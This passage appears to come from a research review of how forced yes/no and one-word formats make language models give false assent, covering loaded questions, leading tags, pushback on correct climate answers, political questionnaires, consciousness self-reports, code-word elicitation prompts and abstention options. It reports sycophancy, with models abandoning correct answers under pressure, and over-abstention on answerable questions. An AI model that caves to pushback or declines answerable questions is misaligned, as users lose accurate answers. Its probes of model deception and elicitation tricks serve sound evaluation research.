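Ignorance explains some of the failures. Lachenmaier and colleagues also asked each model about each party position directly, six times, with some questions worded so that "yes" was correct and others so that "no" was. When GPT-4o got at most one of the six right, it accepted the false assumption in all three of its replies to 85% of the loaded questions. When it got all six right, it rejected the assumption in all three replies to only 53%, so for many questions it could identify the party's real position and still fail to correct a user who had it wrong.

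Lachenmaier and colleagues compare this to human politeness, since people often avoid contradicting each other. GPT-4o also answered 89.5% of the direct questions correctly when the answer was "yes" and 63.6% when it was "no". That gap fits a reluctance to contradict, but a response bias towards "yes" would also produce it.

#### What a yes-or-no limit would add

The models in these studies could answer in any form, so their failures are ordinary errors rather than false assent. The results can still be used to estimate how much a strict yes-or-no limit would add to these failures. The annotators counted a reply that only answered the yes-or-no question as accepting its assumption, so a model that obeyed the limit would be counted as accepting every false assumption.

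On party positions, GPT-4o accepted the false assumption in 41.4% of replies without a yes-or-no limit. The limit would turn the 38.1% that rejected the assumption into false assent, along with up to all of the 20.5% that were unclear, adding between 38% and 59% of replies in total. For Mistral the range is 10% to 36%, because it rarely rejected the assumption even without the limit. On the conference events, GPT-4o's range is 84% to 90%. A yes-or-no limit therefore adds the most false assent in the models that are best at challenging false assumptions, unless they don't follow it.

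Limiting answers to one word would also hide which models had corrected a false premise, because a reply that corrects it and one that accepts it can both be cut to "No". Sieker and colleagues asked whether the audience had not applauded after Lars Klingbeil, then a leader of the Social Democrats, spoke at the CDU conference. GPT-4o began its reply with "No" and explained that Klingbeil hadn't spoken there. Llama also began with "No" when asked whether an audience had applauded as a left-wing politician stopped her magic show at a far-right conference. But it accepted the premise, saying there was no evidence of applause for her, but plenty for the party's own speakers.

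#### Newer models and false alarms

Models that reason before answering do only slightly better. In *Evaluating Reasoning Models for Queries with Presuppositions*, Sathyanathan, Vasisht and Pruthi (2026) turned about 13,000 claims on health, science and general knowledge into requests at five levels of presupposition, from a neutral question to a demand for an article with evidence for the claim. With reasoning on, models including GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro failed to challenge 26% to 42% of the false claims. At the strongest level the range was 37% to 70%, though some of those failures may come from following the instruction to write a supportive article rather than from missing the false assumption.

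Reasoning also made most of the models more likely to take a side. On claims that are partly true, where a neutral answer is correct, Gemini 2.5 Flash was right 18.5% of the time without reasoning and 5.0% with it. Sathyanathan and colleagues read 240 cases in which two open-weight models had supported a false claim. In 57% of them, the model had expressed doubt in its reasoning, so a model's doubts can be missing from its answer even when there is plenty of room to include them.

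The opposite mistake is to challenge a true assumption. *Don't 'Well, Actually' Me Unless You Know What You're Talking About* (Wang, Shwartz and Gonen, 2026) compared methods for catching false presuppositions, most of which make the model check a question's assumptions before answering. Methods that caught more false assumptions also tended to reject more true ones. The simplest method, asking the question with no warning, was the worst at catching false assumptions but did best overall once Wang and colleagues weighted the results by how common questions with false assumptions are. They found false assumptions in about 13% of 100 real questions from a collection of chatbot conversations.

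A model that checks questions for false assumptions can object to more true ones than people expect. On one synthetic set, Gemini 3 Flash with web search correctly judged 93.7% of false assumptions and 76.3% of true ones. If it checked 1,000 questions with one assumption each, 13% of them false, it would catch 122 of the 130 false assumptions but also object to 206 of the 870 true ones, so most of its objections would be wrong. On a set of questions about cancer, it accepted only 31% of the true assumptions, though false assumptions may be more common when patients ask about medicine.

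*Two Axes of LLM Abstention* (2026) found instead that models accepted false premises too often. It used questions from Reddit, half of them with false premises, and asked each model whether the question was sound. On average, Qwen2.5-7B gave sound questions a score of 0.93 and false-premise questions a score of 0.84, so it called most of both kinds sound. The results may differ because Wang and colleagues gave the model a single assumption, written as a statement, to label true or false, while a model that judges a whole question has to find the doubtful assumption first.

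### "Right?" and "maybe?"

A leading question can push a model towards an answer without assuming anything false. Parikh tested this between July and October 2026 by asking models to answer only yes or no. The questions covered 20 personal decisions. Ten were matters of taste, such as naming a cat, and ten were more consequential, such as choosing between job offers. Parikh gave each model the same choice as a neutral question ("Is Luna the better choice?"), with a confident tag ("Luna is the better choice, right?") and with a tentative tag ("Luna is the better choice, maybe?").

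Parikh asked about both options in every decision, each in a new conversation, and averaged the results. Suppose a model says "yes" to the name Luna 80% of the time and to Willow 20% of the time, for an average of 50%. If adding "right?" raises these figures to 90% and 40%, the average becomes 65%, so the effect of the tag is 15 points. Averaging cancels out the model's preference between the names. Subtracting the neutral average from the tagged one cancels out any constant tendency to say "yes", because it raises both equally.

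A habit that changes with the wording would not cancel out, so Parikh checked for one by replacing "yes" and "no" with the letters A and B. Of 49 models that had clearly agreed less when asked "right?", 48 still did. But some other models lost much of their extra agreement. MythoMax, an old open model, went from 32 points of extra agreement to 4, so it had mostly been favouring the word "yes".

#### Tentative and confident users

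The tentative tag drew more agreement than the confident one in 103 of the 106 models, by an average of 27.3 points. Parikh repeated the test with both options named in the prompt ("Luna or Willow") and with a question about whether to choose the option ("Should I go with Luna?"). The tags ranked in the same order each time.

| Average share of "yes" answers | Neutral | "right?" | "maybe?" |
|---|---|---|---|
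| One option named | 48% | 41% | 68% |
| Both options named | 31% | 29% | 59% |
| "Should I go with...?" | 71% | 54% | 75% |

Luna and Willow can't both be the better choice, so with both options named, a model that never agreed to incompatible claims would average at most 50%. The models averaged 59% under "maybe?". However, "Luna is the better choice, maybe?" could mean "Might Luna be better?", and the honest answer to that is "yes" for both names. "I should go with Luna, maybe?" is less open to this reading, and the gap between the tags was smaller with that wording, at 20.6 points. The ambiguity probably explains some of the effect but not all of it.

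Newer models often agree less when a question ends with a confident "right?" than when it is worded neutrally. When the prompt named one option, the "right?" wording raised GPT-3.5 Turbo's agreement by 4 points and lowered GPT-6.1 Sol's by 28, compared with the neutral question. For Anthropic's models, the effect went from a 7-point increase for Claude 3 Haiku to a 39-point decrease for Claude Sonnet 5.5. Five of the six model families that Parikh followed moved in this direction, all but DeepSeek's. A "no" can also be a refusal to judge, so these models may be declining to answer more often rather than disagreeing more.

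When the user instead wrote "I've settled on Luna. Is it the better choice?", agreement rose by 24 points on average, and it rose in 105 of the 106 models. GPT-5.6 Luna agreed 28 points less when asked with "right?" and 48 points more after the plain statement. Both wordings reveal the user's preference, so a model wary of users who seek agreement should agree less in both cases. Parikh concludes that the newer models are reacting to the form of the sentence. Changing "right?" to "correct?" made little difference, which supports that view.

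A developer who tests for sycophancy only with tag questions could conclude that a model is no longer sycophantic even though it still agrees with anyone who states a preference plainly.

#### The choice of neutral question

The apparent effect of adding "right?" also depends on which neutral question is used for comparison. When a change of wording raised a model's agreement with the neutral question by 10 points, its agreement under "right?" typically rose by only about 6. The difference therefore fell by about 4 points, even if the model had not become more resistant to the tag.

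The tag's effect on Claude Haiku 4.5 varied widely with the question's wording. With one option named, the model agreed with 24% of neutral questions and 4% of tagged ones, a drop of 19 points after rounding. With both named, agreement was already only 2% without the tag and fell to 0% with it. With "Should I go with...?", agreement fell from 59% to 8%, a drop of 51 points. Across all the models, 81 agreed significantly less with "right?" in the "Should I go with...?" version, and none agreed more. With both options named, 14 agreed less and 12 agreed more.

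The trend across generations also depends on the prompt's wording. It was clear when the prompt named one option, weaker when it named both, and absent with "Should I go with...?", where old models, like new ones, resisted the tag. The comparison of "maybe?" with "right?" is more reliable because it needs no neutral question.

#### Where the pattern comes from

Parikh also tested four open models whose developers publish copies from different points in training. The base models showed no clear gap between "maybe?" and "right?", but the fully trained models had a gap of 10 to 28 points. In one of them, OLMo 3.1 32B, the extra agreement with a plainly stated preference rose from 19 points to 42 after training on pairs of better and worse replies, then fell to 36.

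This is good evidence that later training can create the gap, at least in these four cases. It doesn't explain why some models resist "right?", since none of the published copies did so at any stage. The companies behind the resistant models may use an extra training step, but it can't be identified from Parikh's data.

#### Personal choices and false claims

Agreeing that Luna is the better name for a cat doesn't affirm anything false, because the question has no correct answer. The user's preference is even a good reason to agree, since a cat's name is largely a matter of what its owner likes. But when a user says "I've settled on Sydney. Is it the capital of Australia?", the user's choice is no reason to say yes.

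Parikh also collected no free-form answers to compare with the restricted ones. A model that would have written "Both are lovely, but if you've settled on Luna, go with it" has not given false assent by answering "yes". The study shows that small changes in wording can greatly change a restricted answer, but it does not show that they can make a model affirm what it would otherwise reject. A tester could check this by attaching the same tags to plainly false claims and running the paired test on each version.

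### Pressing after a correct answer

In November 2026, UNESCO and University College London published a report on how AI models answer climate questions. *AI gets climate science right* (2026), a UN news story carried by Global Issues, reports that the researchers disputed correct answers from 15 models. They first disagreed, then claimed expertise and finally offered made-up evidence, and every model gave way. *AI models abandon climate facts at the first sign of user push-back* (Das, 2026) reports that accuracy fell by 31 to 35 percentage points under this sustained pressure.

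Of the answers that changed, about eight in ten changed at the first sign of disagreement. If the two figures describe the same answers, the first disagreement accounts for a drop of about 25 to 28 points, and everything after it for only another 6 or 7. The smaller later drop doesn't prove that made-up evidence has little effect, because the answers that were easiest to change had already changed by that stage.

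The first challenge can be as mild as "I actually don't think that is right", an example from Leona Verdadero, the report's lead author at UNESCO. Like "I've settled on Luna", this plainly states the user's view, and that kind of wording raised agreement in almost all of Parikh's models.

The news stories differ on how many models confirmed false statements, such as that carbon dioxide is not the main driver of climate change. Heath (2026), in *AI models are easy to pressure into giving false climate information*, writes that every model eventually did, while Global Issues says this of only some. The difference matters for false assent because a model that retreats from "Carbon dioxide is the main driver" to "Scientists still debate this" has abandoned a correct answer but hasn't affirmed the opposite.

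A yes-or-no limit would remove that halfway position, so a model under pressure would have to stand firm or reverse itself completely. Of the models that would have hedged, some might stand firm and others might reverse, so the limit could reduce the number of abandoned answers while increasing the number of outright false ones. The climate results don't show whether this happens, because none of the news stories gives the format of the replies.

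#### Asking until the answer changes

Repeated questions can produce a false "yes" even if the model doesn't respond to pressure at all. Suppose a model wrongly answers "yes" to a question with probability $p$ each time, and the user asks it $k$ times in separate conversations, stopping at the first "yes". The chance that the user gets one is

$$1 - (1-p)^k$$

If each attempt independently has a 10% chance of producing a mistaken "yes", the user has a 41% chance of getting one within five attempts and a 65% chance within ten. A user who then quotes only the last answer will present a rare mistake as the model's view. Free-form answers have the same weakness, but an explanation at least gives other people something to check.

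Within a single conversation, a model's answers to a repeated question are not independent, because its earlier answers are part of its input. A tester therefore needs a comparison in which the user repeats the question without disagreeing. Otherwise, the tester will attribute to pressure some changes that would have happened anyway. Huang and Zhang's replay method serves the same purpose by removing only the disputing line from a conversation.

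#### Pressing and restricting together

Users often combine pressure and a format restriction in the same message. For example, a model might explain that nobody has accused the mayor of anything, and the user replies, "Just answer yes or no." The demand suggests that the explanation was unwelcome and forbids the model from repeating it, even though the user hasn't disagreed with it.

In *Are You Sure You're Sure?*, Llama-3.1-8B gave up correct answers less often when the demand for a concise answer came in the original question instead of the user's pushback. Moving the demand changed the pushback, but it also shortened the model's first answer. A short answer might be easier or harder to abandon than a long one, so this result alone can't establish that a demand for brevity makes pushback more effective.

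In Vetticaden and colleagues' test, a lawyer got most of the evasive witnesses to accept a statement. This test also combined several kinds of pressure, and the witnesses could still qualify their answers.

A cleaner test would start every trial from the same free-form answer, in which the model correctly rejects a claim, and vary only the user's next message.

| User's next message | Disagreement | Yes-or-no limit | Invented share of answers that affirm the claim |
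|---|---|---|---|
| "Please answer again." | No | No | 5% |
| "I don't think that's right. Please answer again." | Yes | No | 25% |
| "Please answer again, yes or no only." | No | Yes | 15% |
| "I don't think that's right. Please answer again, yes or no only." | Yes | Yes | 60% |

With these invented figures, disagreement alone adds 20 points and the limit alone adds 10. If the two simply added up, the last message would produce 35%. It produces 60%, so the combination adds a further 25 points. In symbols, with $r_0$, $r_D$, $r_F$ and $r_{DF}$ for the four shares in the order of the table, the extra effect is

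$$(r_{DF} - r_F) - (r_D - r_0)$$

A positive result would mean that disagreement does more harm when the model can't explain itself. A negative result would mean that the limit makes the model less likely to give in, perhaps because it can no longer concede gradually. For a loaded question, the tester would have to count both "yes" and "no" as contradictions, since either answer implies that the mayor took bribes, which the model has just denied.

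## Forced answers on contested opinions and on the model itself

Researchers often give language models a political questionnaire that includes the statement "the rich are too highly taxed". No record can settle whether that statement is true, whereas a tester who asks about the mayor's bribes can check whether anyone has accused the mayor. If a model answers "agree" to the statement about taxes, the tester can only compare that answer with the model's other answers.

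The paired test does this with the model's free-form answers. The tester can also reword the question and force an answer again. If the model agrees under one wording and disagrees under another, it has no settled position, so neither answer reflects one.

### The Political Compass

The Political Compass Test asks people to respond to 62 statements with "strongly disagree", "disagree", "agree" or "strongly agree", with no neutral option. It then places them on an economic scale from left to right and a social scale from libertarian to authoritarian. In *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?* (2024), Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues found 12 earlier papers that had given the test to language models. Ten of them used prompts meant to make the model pick one of the four options, and one of the ten argued that this gave the model "the freedom to manifest its inherent biases".

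Röttger and colleagues removed the instruction to choose and showed ten models only each statement and the four options. They then added instructions of increasing force, from "Only answer with the label" to a plea saying that the user would otherwise lose their job and their grandmother would die.

| Model | Picked one option when not told to | Picked one option when told to |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (two versions) | Never | Almost never, whatever the instruction |
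| GPT-3.5 (two versions) | 0 and 1 of 62 statements | At least 80.6% of statements |
| Llama 2 (three sizes) | 6.5% to 45.2% | Complied with plain instructions but not with pleas |
| Mistral 7B, first version | 75.8% | 100% |

The researchers read 100 of the replies that didn't pick an option when the model was free not to. In 95 of them the model said it could not express an opinion, and in 63 it gave arguments for both sides. A forced "agree" from such a model is false assent, much like the opinions people gave in the Cincinnati survey about a law that didn't exist. Another 22 replies argued for only one side. For those, a forced answer may just shorten what the model would have written anyway.

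A model's statement "I don't have personal opinions" is also weak evidence that it has none, because developers train models to stay neutral on contested questions. A model can say this and still favour one side in other work. The free-form answer shows what the model would say by default, which is enough to identify false assent, but it can't rule out an underlying bias.

To test the effect of rewording, the researchers changed only the opening question, such as from "What is your opinion" to "What is your view", and kept the plea about losing a job. Across ten wordings, GPT-3.5 gave contradictory answers to 23 of the 62 statements and Mistral to 14. GPT-3.5 agreed that sex outside marriage is usually immoral when asked for its "thoughts" and disagreed when asked for its "view". Each model's overall position moved farther than the distance between Joe Biden and Donald Trump on the test's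 chart for 2020. But both models stayed in the left-libertarian quarter of the chart under every wording, so their general political leaning was much steadier than their answers to particular statements.

Finally, Röttger and colleagues asked the same two models to write about each statement, for example in a blog post or an opinion piece. GPT-3.5 mostly agreed with 19 statements in the multiple-choice format but mostly disagreed with them in its writing, and Mistral did so with 23. Neither model changed from disagreeing to agreeing on any statement. Random instability would have produced some changes in both directions, so either the list of options pushed the models towards agreeing or the writing tasks pushed them towards disagreeing. About two-thirds of the changes that affected the economic scale were to the right, so both models looked further left in the forced format than in their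 writing.

The prompts for these essays told the models to take a clear stance by agreeing or disagreeing, so the experiment compares short forced answers with long ones. Without that instruction, the models would probably have written more of the neutral replies they gave in the first test. When the wording changed, GPT-3.5's essays contradicted one another on 13 statements and Mistral's on 10. Röttger and colleagues therefore recommend testing models on the tasks people actually use them for, trying many wordings, and limiting any conclusion to the setting of the test.

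### Newer tests and neutral options

Researchers still use the questionnaire. *Language Non-Invariance in the Ideological Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) gives models all 62 statements in several languages and sends each one separately, so that earlier answers can't influence later ones. This controls for one source of instability but keeps the forced format.

*The Neutral Mask* (2026) argues that the format may have created the left-wing lean that many studies report. The model it tested gave balanced responses to all 84 political prompts. A forced questionnaire makes balance impossible, and the answers a model then defaults to may happen to be ones the questionnaire scores as progressive. The study's measure of partisanship put the model slightly off centre, in a direction that would suggest right-leaning text. If forced questionnaires exposed a hidden lean, they should place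 this model on the right, but they usually place models on the left. Only a study that gave the same model both kinds of test could settle the point.

The choice of questionnaire matters even when the answer format stays the same. *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice* (2026) found that models gave progressive answers to 67 policy questions from a Swiss voting guide but made centrist choices on real Swiss ballot proposals. The voting guide's options are "yes", "rather yes", "rather no" and "no", which let a model express a weak view but don't let it answer that it has no view.

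Adding a middle option doesn't fully solve this. As *Are LLMs (Really) Ideological?* (2025) explains, people who choose the middle of a scale may hold a moderate view or be undecided, so "maybe" means something different from "I choose not to answer". It also points out that Röttger and colleagues did not test an option to decline.

Later studies let models avoid choosing a side, and their results seem to conflict. *Mind the Gap* (2026) let 24 models answer "equal preference" or "depends" when asked which of two things they valued more. The models gave one of these two answers between 48.2% and 100% of the time, which suggests that a forced choice would have hidden a great deal of indifference or doubt. But in the social bias tests in *To Compare, or Not to Compare* (2026), adding "Skip" or "Prefer not to answer" rarely changed the measured bias by more than 5 percentage points. When the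 models chose an answer, they leaned much the same way as when they were forced to choose.

Both results can be true at once. Suppose a model must respond to 100 statements and agrees with 60. When it may skip statements, it skips 50, agrees with 30 and disagrees with 20. In both cases it agrees with 60% of the statements it answers, so its average lean is the same. But half of its forced answers were to statements it would have skipped. A forced questionnaire can therefore give a fair estimate of a model's average lean while misrepresenting how it would respond on individual subjects.

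The same study found hardly any relation between how often models skipped and how biased they were, so it warns against the opposite mistake of treating frequent skipping as a sign of fairness.

### "Are you conscious?"

Questions about a model's own mind have no answer key either, because nobody can currently check whether a model is conscious. Šekrst (2026), in *Who Put the I in AI?*, put such questions to a small open model, OLMo 2, 25 times each. It answered "Are you conscious?" with no 23 times and yes twice. When the prompt also required a one-word answer without hedging, it answered no 15 times and yes 9 times. "Yes" answers rose from 8% to 36%, but with so few trials the true increase could plausibly be anywhere from about 6 to 50 percentage points.

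This is a fairly clear case of false assent, since the model usually denied the claim when it could write freely. Nothing in the added instruction suggested "yes". One possible reason is that the model had learned its denial as a set phrase. When it could write freely, it typically began with "As an AI language model, I do not possess consciousness". In the training data, Šekrst found the words "as an AI language model" about 0.3 times per billion tokens in a large collection of general text, but more than 2,000 times per billion in the example dialogues used later to teach the model to be an assistant. A one-word limit rules out the phrase, so the model has to choose "yes" or "no" without it.

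Neither answer is good evidence about consciousness. Šekrst argues that a statement is evidence of an inner state only if the state helped cause it, as rain helps cause a witness to report rain. A denial that developers trained into a model fails this condition, as does an affirmation that the model learned from human writing. OLMo 2 answered yes 19 times out of 25 when the prompt told it to ignore its guidelines. That instruction also changed which answer was obedient, so the result doesn't establish that the model was revealing the truth.

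Larger models seem steadier in their answers. In *No Reliable Evidence of Self-Reported Sentience in Large Language Models*, Kaiser and Enderby (2026) asked open-weight models with up to 120 billion parameters more than a hundred questions about consciousness and experience, and allowed only "Yes" or "No". They also negated each question to check for response bias. The models consistently attributed consciousness to humans and denied it of themselves, so a one-word format evidently doesn't make every model claim to be conscious.

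Kaiser and Enderby then looked for signs that the models represented their denials as false. They trained small programs, called truth classifiers, to detect from a model's internal activity which answer it represented as correct. To keep the classifiers from merely predicting the model's next word, they included training examples in which the prompt ordered the model always to answer "Yes" or always "No". A model ordered to answer "Yes" will do so even when it represents "No" as correct, and the best classifiers still output "No" in such cases. On the questions about sentience, the classifiers gave no clear sign that the denials were untruthful.

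The best evidence on the other side is a 2025 experiment by Berg and colleagues, which Kaiser and Enderby describe. Berg's team weakened features inside a Llama model that they associated with deception and role-play, and the model then claimed to be conscious more often. If those features represent deception, the model's usual denials might be a kind of lie. Šekrst suggests instead that the model was drawing on the way people write about themselves, and that neither answer involved deception. A classifier can't fully settle this, because training a model to deny being conscious may also teach it to represent the denial as true.

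Forced answers about consciousness can also fail the rewording test completely. In *Model Hypnosis*, Boix-Adsera and Tessler (2026) required Claude Sonnet 5 to answer the question with one digit for "no" or another for "yes". Changing an irrelevant list before the question moved its answer from "no" in every trial to "yes" in every trial. They had searched for lists with this effect, so ordinary text would usually do much less. But each prompt on its own gave a consistent answer, so repeating a forced question in the same words is a poor test of whether the answer means anything.

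According to Šekrst, Anthropic asks its models in its published principles to remain uncertain about whether they are conscious. If Sonnet 5 does so when it can write freely, both digits were false assent.

### Forced comparisons of a model's own behaviour

A model's answers about what it does are easier to check than its answers about what it feels. In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) measured how twelve models (counting a model with and without reasoning as two) behaved in nine tests, then asked them to predict the results. One test measured how often a model gave up a correct answer when a user objected, in each of 23 academic subjects. The direct question was in how many of 100 "situations like this" the model would give up its answer, and the model had to reply with one number.

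The score was the correlation between predicted and actual rates, which is +1 if the two rise and fall exactly together and 0 if they are unrelated. Direct predictions averaged +0.04, so they were nearly unrelated to the actual rates. Many models predicted 0% for any behavior that would reflect badly on them. Llama-3.3-70B, for example, predicted that it would never give up a correct answer in any subject, so its predictions couldn't show in which subjects it was most likely to do so.

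The researchers also described two situations, A and B, and asked the model in which one it was more likely to take the action. It had to answer with one letter, though one version also allowed "EQUAL". The average correlation rose to +0.22. The forced choice covered only eight of the nine tests, but direct predictions averaged only about +0.06 on those same eight.

| Correlation with actual behaviour | Direct prediction | Forced choice |
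|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5, reasoning off | +0.04 | +0.26 |
| Claude Sonnet 5, reasoning on | −0.06 | +0.42 |
| GPT-5.5, reasoning off | +0.03 | +0.12 |
| GPT-5.5, reasoning on | +0.12 | +0.39 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, reasoning off | −0.11 | +0.01 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, reasoning on | +0.09 | +0.45 |
| Six smaller models, average | +0.06 | +0.18 |

These results are evidence that a forced choice can draw out information. A model can answer "0%" every time it is asked directly how likely it is to misbehave. When asked to compare two situations, it has to pick one, and it can do so without admitting that it would misbehave in either. In all three large models, the forced choice helped more when the model could reason first. The figures come from slightly different sets of tests, so small differences between rows mean little.

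The direct question also restricted the models' answers, to a single number, so the result doesn't show that a forced answer is better than a free one. A correlation of +0.22 is also weak, accounting for only about 5% of the variation in behaviour. When the models could see the exact test questions, the forced choice lost its advantage, scoring +0.22 against +0.24 for direct predictions.

Most of the information from the forced choice was probably about AI assistants in general rather than the individual model. When Blandfort and Pawar asked directly about "capable AI agents in general" instead of "you", the correlation rose from +0.04 to +0.16 without any forced comparison. The average behaviour of the other models predicted a model's behaviour far better, at +0.53, and didn't require asking that model anything. Models seem to leave out this general knowledge when a question sounds like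 an accusation, and the forced choice seems to have recovered some of it.

### Code words and secret channels

Some prompts try to get around a model's supposed reluctance by offering it a secret way to answer. *Existential Conversations with Large Language Models* (2024) reproduces one that Mikhail Samin posted on LessWrong. The user whispered to Claude that nobody would see its reply if it whispered too, and asked for a story about its situation. Claude whispered back a story about an AI called Charlie with hopes, dreams and fears. When the user then whispered a question about its consciousness, Claude called this something "that I ponder often".

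The user had already introduced secrecy and the idea that someone might be watching. A model that continues text to match what came before would produce a secretive confession after that opening, whether or not it had anything to confess.

A code word would make the suggestion more specific. For example, a prompt might ask "Are you hiding something?", demand one word, and tell the model to say "apple" if the answer is yes but it isn't allowed to say so. This suggests that a ban may exist and gives the model a word for defying it. Answering "apple" would mean both that the model is hiding something and that somebody has forbidden it to say so. A model that would write "I'm not aware of hiding anything, though I can't fully inspect myself" in a free response can't say that in one word.

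How much "apple" should change anyone's mind depends on how often a model with nothing to hide would say it. If $B$ means that the model has a hidden belief and $w$ means that it says the code word, then

$$\frac{P(B \mid w)}{P(\text{not } B \mid w)} = \frac{P(B)}{P(\text{not } B)} \times \frac{P(w \mid B)}{P(w \mid \text{not } B)}$$

As an invented example, suppose a model with a hidden belief would say "apple" 60% of the time, and a model without one would still say it 50% of the time because the prompt reads like the start of a spy story. The last fraction is then 60/50, or 1.2. Someone who began with a 1% suspicion should raise it only to about 1.2%, even if the reply looks startling.

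A tester can estimate the second of those rates by offering the same code word with a question that could involve no secret, such as "Are you a giraffe?" They can also reverse the word's meaning, so that "apple" stands for "no, but I am not allowed to say so". If the model says "apple" about equally often in every version, it is responding to the offer of a code word. A stronger test would give some copies of a model a real secret and an order to keep it, then check whether only those copies use the word.

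Blandfort and Pawar tried a more careful way of letting models answer without admitting anything. In a list experiment, a technique from survey research, a model sees a list of behaviours and reports only how many it would carry out. The tester compares the average count with and without one sensitive behaviour on the list. If the average is 1.8 without it and 2.1 with it, the estimated rate for the sensitive behaviour is 30%, though no single reply shows whether the model would do it. On six smaller models and four tests, the correlation between these estimates and actual behaviour was 0.00, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.09 to +0.10. If those models had accurate knowledge of themselves that they were merely unwilling to admit, the estimates should have correlated at least somewhat with their behaviour. This part of the study didn't include larger models, which might differ.

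### The case for forced choice

Researchers have good practical reasons to force answers. Fixed options let them give every model a number, and anyone can repeat the count. If models answer in free text, a person or another model has to decide whether a long reply amounts to agreement. *Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models* (2025) defends the Political Compass on these grounds, as a consistent and manageable basis for large comparisons, but accepts that its results describe only the answers models give in that format. It also cites research in which models leaned in the same direction on different questionnaires.

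Questionnaires with similar forced formats could share the same distortion, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between a forced questionnaire and free writing would be. Several recent studies therefore collect open text. *Only a Little to the Left* (2025) takes its questions from the World Values Survey, varies the prompts and uses software to detect the stance in open replies. *Framing the Narrative* (2026) uses a five-point scale to get comparable figures and adds open text in part because such scales can bias answers towards agreeing.

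Forcing an answer also prevents evasion, as a precise question about his Swiss account would have done with Bronston. But Bronston knew whether he had held an account. If a model has no view on taxes to hide, a forced choice will still make it state one. A tester can often detect this by swapping the order of the options, as Blandfort and Pawar did in half of their runs.

Some software forces models to choose, for instance by making them label a news article "left" or "right". A test with the same forced format is appropriate for that use, because it shows what answers the software will receive. It is a mistake to report the result as the model's opinion, because the same model might have told a reader that the article was neither.

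## Answer formats that leave room for a qualification

Software can get a short answer from a model without forcing it to choose "yes" or "no". Whoever writes the prompt or builds the form can permit another answer, leave space for an explanation, or add a check before or after the model replies. Each of these defences resembles a courtroom practice.

| Defence | What it makes possible | Courtroom counterpart |
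|---|---|---|
| Escape option | The model answers "cannot tell" | A witness says "I don't know" |
| "False premise" option | The model rejects the question's assumption | A witness says "I can't answer yes or no" |
| Reasoning before the answer | The model works the answer out first | A witness thinks before speaking |
| Separate first step | Software stops a faulty question | A lawyer objects before the answer |
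| Free-text field beside the answer | The model adds a condition or doubt | A witness explains after the answer, or on redirect |
| Outside check | Software withholds an unsupported answer | A judge strikes an answer, but before the jury hears it |

In court, the person who objects is not the person who answers. With most of these defences, the same model has to do both.

### Escape options and over-abstention

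An escape option helps only if the model uses it at the right times. In Usman's trials, GPT-5.5 always took the option, while most open-weight models ignored it. Usman recommends software that flags any required field with a closed list of answers and no escape option. This would have flagged the lists that led GPT-5.5 to invent answers, but it would not have stopped the models that ignored the option from inventing theirs.

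Models can also decline questions they could have answered correctly, which researchers call over-abstention. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, gave 500 short factual questions to four small open models, each at three stages of training. When the prompt told them to abstain if their chance of being right was below 75%, they abstained on 20% of questions on average. Adding the line "Reply with only your answer, or with 'I abstain'" raised this to 91%. The models were right on 35% to 61% of questions when they had to answer, so with the added line they abstained on many questions they could have answered correctly.

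That line both names the escape option and restricts the reply. Results from other prompts suggest that these two features have opposite effects on abstention. Asking the models to reply in a few words lowered abstention from 20% to 9%, while permitting them to say "I don't know", with no limit on format, produced an abstention rate of 55%. Moon also cites work by Ling and colleagues in which adding "Unknown" to true-or-false questions inflated abstention.

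*What the Abstention Option Measures* (2026) added "Cannot be determined" to multiple-choice questions that always had an answer. SmolLM2-1.7B, a very small model, chose it for 13.0% of general-knowledge questions and 0.8% of common-sense ones. One retrained version chose it for 67.8% and 34.1%, and its accuracy fell by 33 and 30 percentage points when the option was added. An escape option that is harmless in one model can therefore greatly reduce accuracy in a retrained version of it.

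### When abstaining pays

How often a model should abstain depends on the penalty for a wrong answer, as it did for Koriat and Goldsmith's students. If a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses $L$ points and abstaining earns 0, answering has a higher expected score than abstaining only when the chance of being right exceeds $L/(1+L)$. With $L = 3$, the threshold is 75%. A model with an 80% chance of being right gains an average of 0.8 − 3 × 0.2, or 0.2 points, by answering. At 70%, it loses an average of 0.2 points.

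If exactly one of "yes" and "no" is right, the likelier word has at least a 50% chance of being right, so a penalty of 1 point or less for a wrong answer never justifies abstaining. But both words may be wrong when the question is loaded. If each has only a 5% chance of being right, even a penalty of a tenth of a point justifies abstaining.

Software that applies a threshold must therefore use the chance that the answer is right, not its probability relative to the other permitted word. In the example of the post without its replies, blocking raised the probability of "yes" from 6% to 60%, so a program that accepted anything above 50% would have accepted it.

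Kalai and colleagues propose in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) that tests state the threshold and the penalty in the prompt. For a threshold $t$, the matching penalty is $t/(1-t)$. The paper gives a penalty of 2 for a threshold of 75%, but as Moon notes, the penalty should be 3. A penalty of 2 implies a threshold of 67%.

Stating the rule does not make models follow it. In *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) told ten models, including GPT-5-mini and Gemini 3 Flash, how many points they would lose for a wrong answer, with penalties ranging from 0.1 to 100. At a penalty of 100, a model should answer only if it is at least 99% confident. On a very difficult exam, the models still answered nearly every question and were often wrong. Telling them to decide based on their own confidence made almost no difference. *Honesty over Accuracy*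 (2025) also used prompts with penalties of up to 100 points, and Moon reports that these only partly changed whether models abstained.

In Moon's own tests, raising the stated threshold from 50% to 90% should have made the models abstain more. Instead, abstention fell by 5.5 points without the "I abstain" line and by 0.8 points with it, though with the line it had little room to rise. A developer who adds a scoring rule and an option to abstain together therefore can't assume that a rise in abstentions means the model is weighing the risk.

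### Telling the model that the question may be faulty

Like Stevenson, the expert in the thumb case, a model that recognises a false premise needs an option other than "I don't know". The closest test of such an option is an October 2026 study in which Kim and Jung removed the correct answer from mathematics questions and let models write "ABSTAIN".

Every prompt set a score of 4 points for a right answer, 0 for abstaining and usually −1 for a wrong answer. Kim and Jung compared three instructions. The first told the model only to maximise its expected score, the second to abstain if unsure, and the third to abstain if none of the choices was correct. They also tested the third instruction while forbidding any written explanation.

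| Share of questions on which the model chose a wrong option | Score only | "If you are unsure" | "If none... is correct" | Same, no written reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 24.8% | 23.2% | 14.4% | 15.5% |
| GPT-5-nano | 26.6% | 23.9% | 18.9% | 20.1% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 44.2% | 51.1% | 31.0% | 58.4% |
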